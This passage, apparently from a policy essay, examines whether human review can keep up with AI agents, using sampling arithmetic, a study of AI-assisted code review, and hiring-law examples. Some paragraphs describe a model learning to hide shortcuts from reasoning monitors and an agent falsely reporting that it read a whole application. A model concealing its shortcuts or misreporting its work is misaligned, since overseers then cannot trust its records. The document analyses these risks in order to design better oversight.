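Nine reviewers for one agent would usually cost more than the agent saves. One reviewer checking 10% of the agent's actions is affordable, but she would spend nearly seven hours a day making two-minute judgements, which would likely cause automation bias. If the agent runs overnight, it would also have to wait until morning for her approval unless the employer added a second shift.

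The share of actions that people can review also shrinks as a company adds agents. One reviewer can handle 240 actions in eight hours, which is 12% of one agent's actions, 1.2% of ten agents' and 0.12% of a hundred agents'. A company that hired no more reviewers would move from the second row of the table to well below the third, even if it had not decided that the risk had fallen.

Which actions she reviews matters more. Suppose ten of the day's 2,000 actions are harmful and she catches 40% of the harmful ones she reviews, the rate assumed earlier for the recruiter. Reviewing everything would catch four a day and take 67 hours. Reviewing a random 1% would take 40 minutes a day and catch one harmful action every 25 days on average. If good triggers put eight of the ten harmful actions into that 1%, she would catch about three a day in the same 40 minutes.

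This is the best argument for approval at chosen points, but it depends on the organisation knowing in advance which kinds of action are harmful. She never sees the other two harmful actions, and she might not see a new kind of mistake either.

Random sampling can find mistakes that nobody predicted, as long as they recur. If a fault affects 1% of the agent's actions, a random sample of 20 a day has an 87% chance of including at least one case within ten days. If the reviewer catches only 40% of the faulty actions she checks, her chance of noticing the fault in that time falls to 55%. Over those ten days the fault affects about 200 actions, so sampling suits mistakes that someone can undo.

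### 802 developers and their reviewers

At software companies, AI is already producing work faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured by accepted pull requests (proposed code changes). By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 a month, up from 21.2. The researchers attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to developers adopting and using AI tools, and can't tell how much of the rest was due to AI.

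The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But the share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

These percentages understate the shift, because the total number of changes at the company also grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. Of every 100 changes before the order, about 11 had no human reviewer. By the end, there were about 310 changes for every 100 before, and about 99 of them had no human reviewer, nine times as many. The number with a written comment still grew, from about 39 to 65, so people weren't reviewing less overall, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, too little to keep up with the changes.

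Reviewers seem to have checked AI-written changes at least as closely as others. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments. The shortage of reviewers affected both kinds of change.

A revert rate counts only the mistakes that someone notices and chooses to undo. It leaves out undiscovered security flaws and faults that developers repair with a new change. The researchers found no sign of extra repairs soon after AI-written changes, but they call that evidence suggestive. They also warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. The total number of reverts can also rise while the rate stays flat. Reverts per developer did increase, though more slowly than output.

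In hiring, a revert rate would be even less informative, because employers rarely learn of a wrongful rejection. If an agent doubled the number of applications an employer handled, the employer could report that it reversed no more of its rejections than before, but that might only mean nobody had checked them.

He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without a person. As the work increased, the company they studied mostly let automation handle the review that people could not keep up with. Other companies may see smaller gains in output, because this one was an unusually favourable case with no limits on spending for AI tools.

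### Whether written reasoning can serve as a record

Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act. A manager can read this text much faster than a log of 2,000 actions, which makes it tempting to keep as the record of a decision.

An agent's written reasoning can be useful to reviewers. IMDA describes a trial by Google and Singapore government agencies in which an agent helped people apply for social assistance and often included personal details that the application didn't need. Its written reasoning showed that it sometimes treated the details as relevant or assumed that it had to pass on everything it had received, so the testers could see which instructions to change. IMDA suggests logging an agent's plan and reasoning for users to check, and the reviewers at Dayos audit such text.

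IMDA also warns that written reasoning "may not be a faithful explanation of the agent's actions", citing research by the AI developer Anthropic titled *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*.

Training could make the problem worse. If a developer penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned taking a shortcut, the model might learn to stop mentioning shortcuts but go on taking them. An auditor who read only the reasoning would then report an improvement.

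An employer can't tell from the text whether the developer's training made the model less candid. The employer could ask about this in its contract with the developer, and a regulator could require developers to disclose it. The employer also needs a separate record of what the agent did. If the hiring agent writes that it read all of application 212, but the log shows that it opened only the first of three pages, the employer should rely on the log.

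The same caution applies to explanations for applicants. The software company Workday says its recruiting agent gives the reasons for each recommendation, which helps a recruiter question it. But in the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU's Court of Justice required an account of the procedure "actually applied". An employer that forwarded an agent's reasoning to a rejected applicant could not be sure of meeting this standard, because the stated reasons may not be the real ones. Rerunning the agent several times on an altered CV would be a better test than relying on its explanation.

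### Whether this still counts as human oversight

Supporters of requiring approval only at chosen points can argue that people have always supervised this way. A finance director, for example, sets spending limits, approves the largest payments and has someone audit a sample of the rest. One person who carefully reviews 20 important actions may well prevent more harm than nine tired people who click through 2,000. Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require human approval of every decision.

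The comparison with the finance director has limits, because her staff can refuse an odd instruction or tell her that something looks wrong, and they may lose their jobs for a serious mistake. An organisation has to build equivalent safeguards for an agent in advance, through triggers and alerts, and it has a commercial reason to limit the number of triggers.

Critics can also object that some of this oversight isn't human. IMDA suggests using agents to monitor other agents. A person who decides how to respond to a monitor's alert is overseeing the system, but nobody considers an action that the monitor wrongly clears. Calling the whole arrangement "human oversight" then gives the false comfort that Green warned about.

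Whether human approval can keep pace with AI agents depends partly on what the law protects. Sampling and alerts seem to be fair human oversight for an office agent that files documents, because a person can still find and undo most mistakes. But the UK regulator's draft guidance says that spot checks don't amount to meaningful human involvement in decisions that significantly affect someone. A UK employer could sample 5% of its agent's rejections and truthfully claim to oversee the agent, but the other 95% would still be solely automated decisions, and the employer would owe those applicants the four safeguards.

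Organisations could make claims of human oversight easier to judge by reporting separate figures for each kind of oversight. An employer might disclose that, of its agent's 2,000 daily actions, a person approved 20 in advance and checked another 20 afterwards, while software alone monitored the remaining 1,960. If those 1,960 included rejections of job applicants, a regulator could examine the rejections first.
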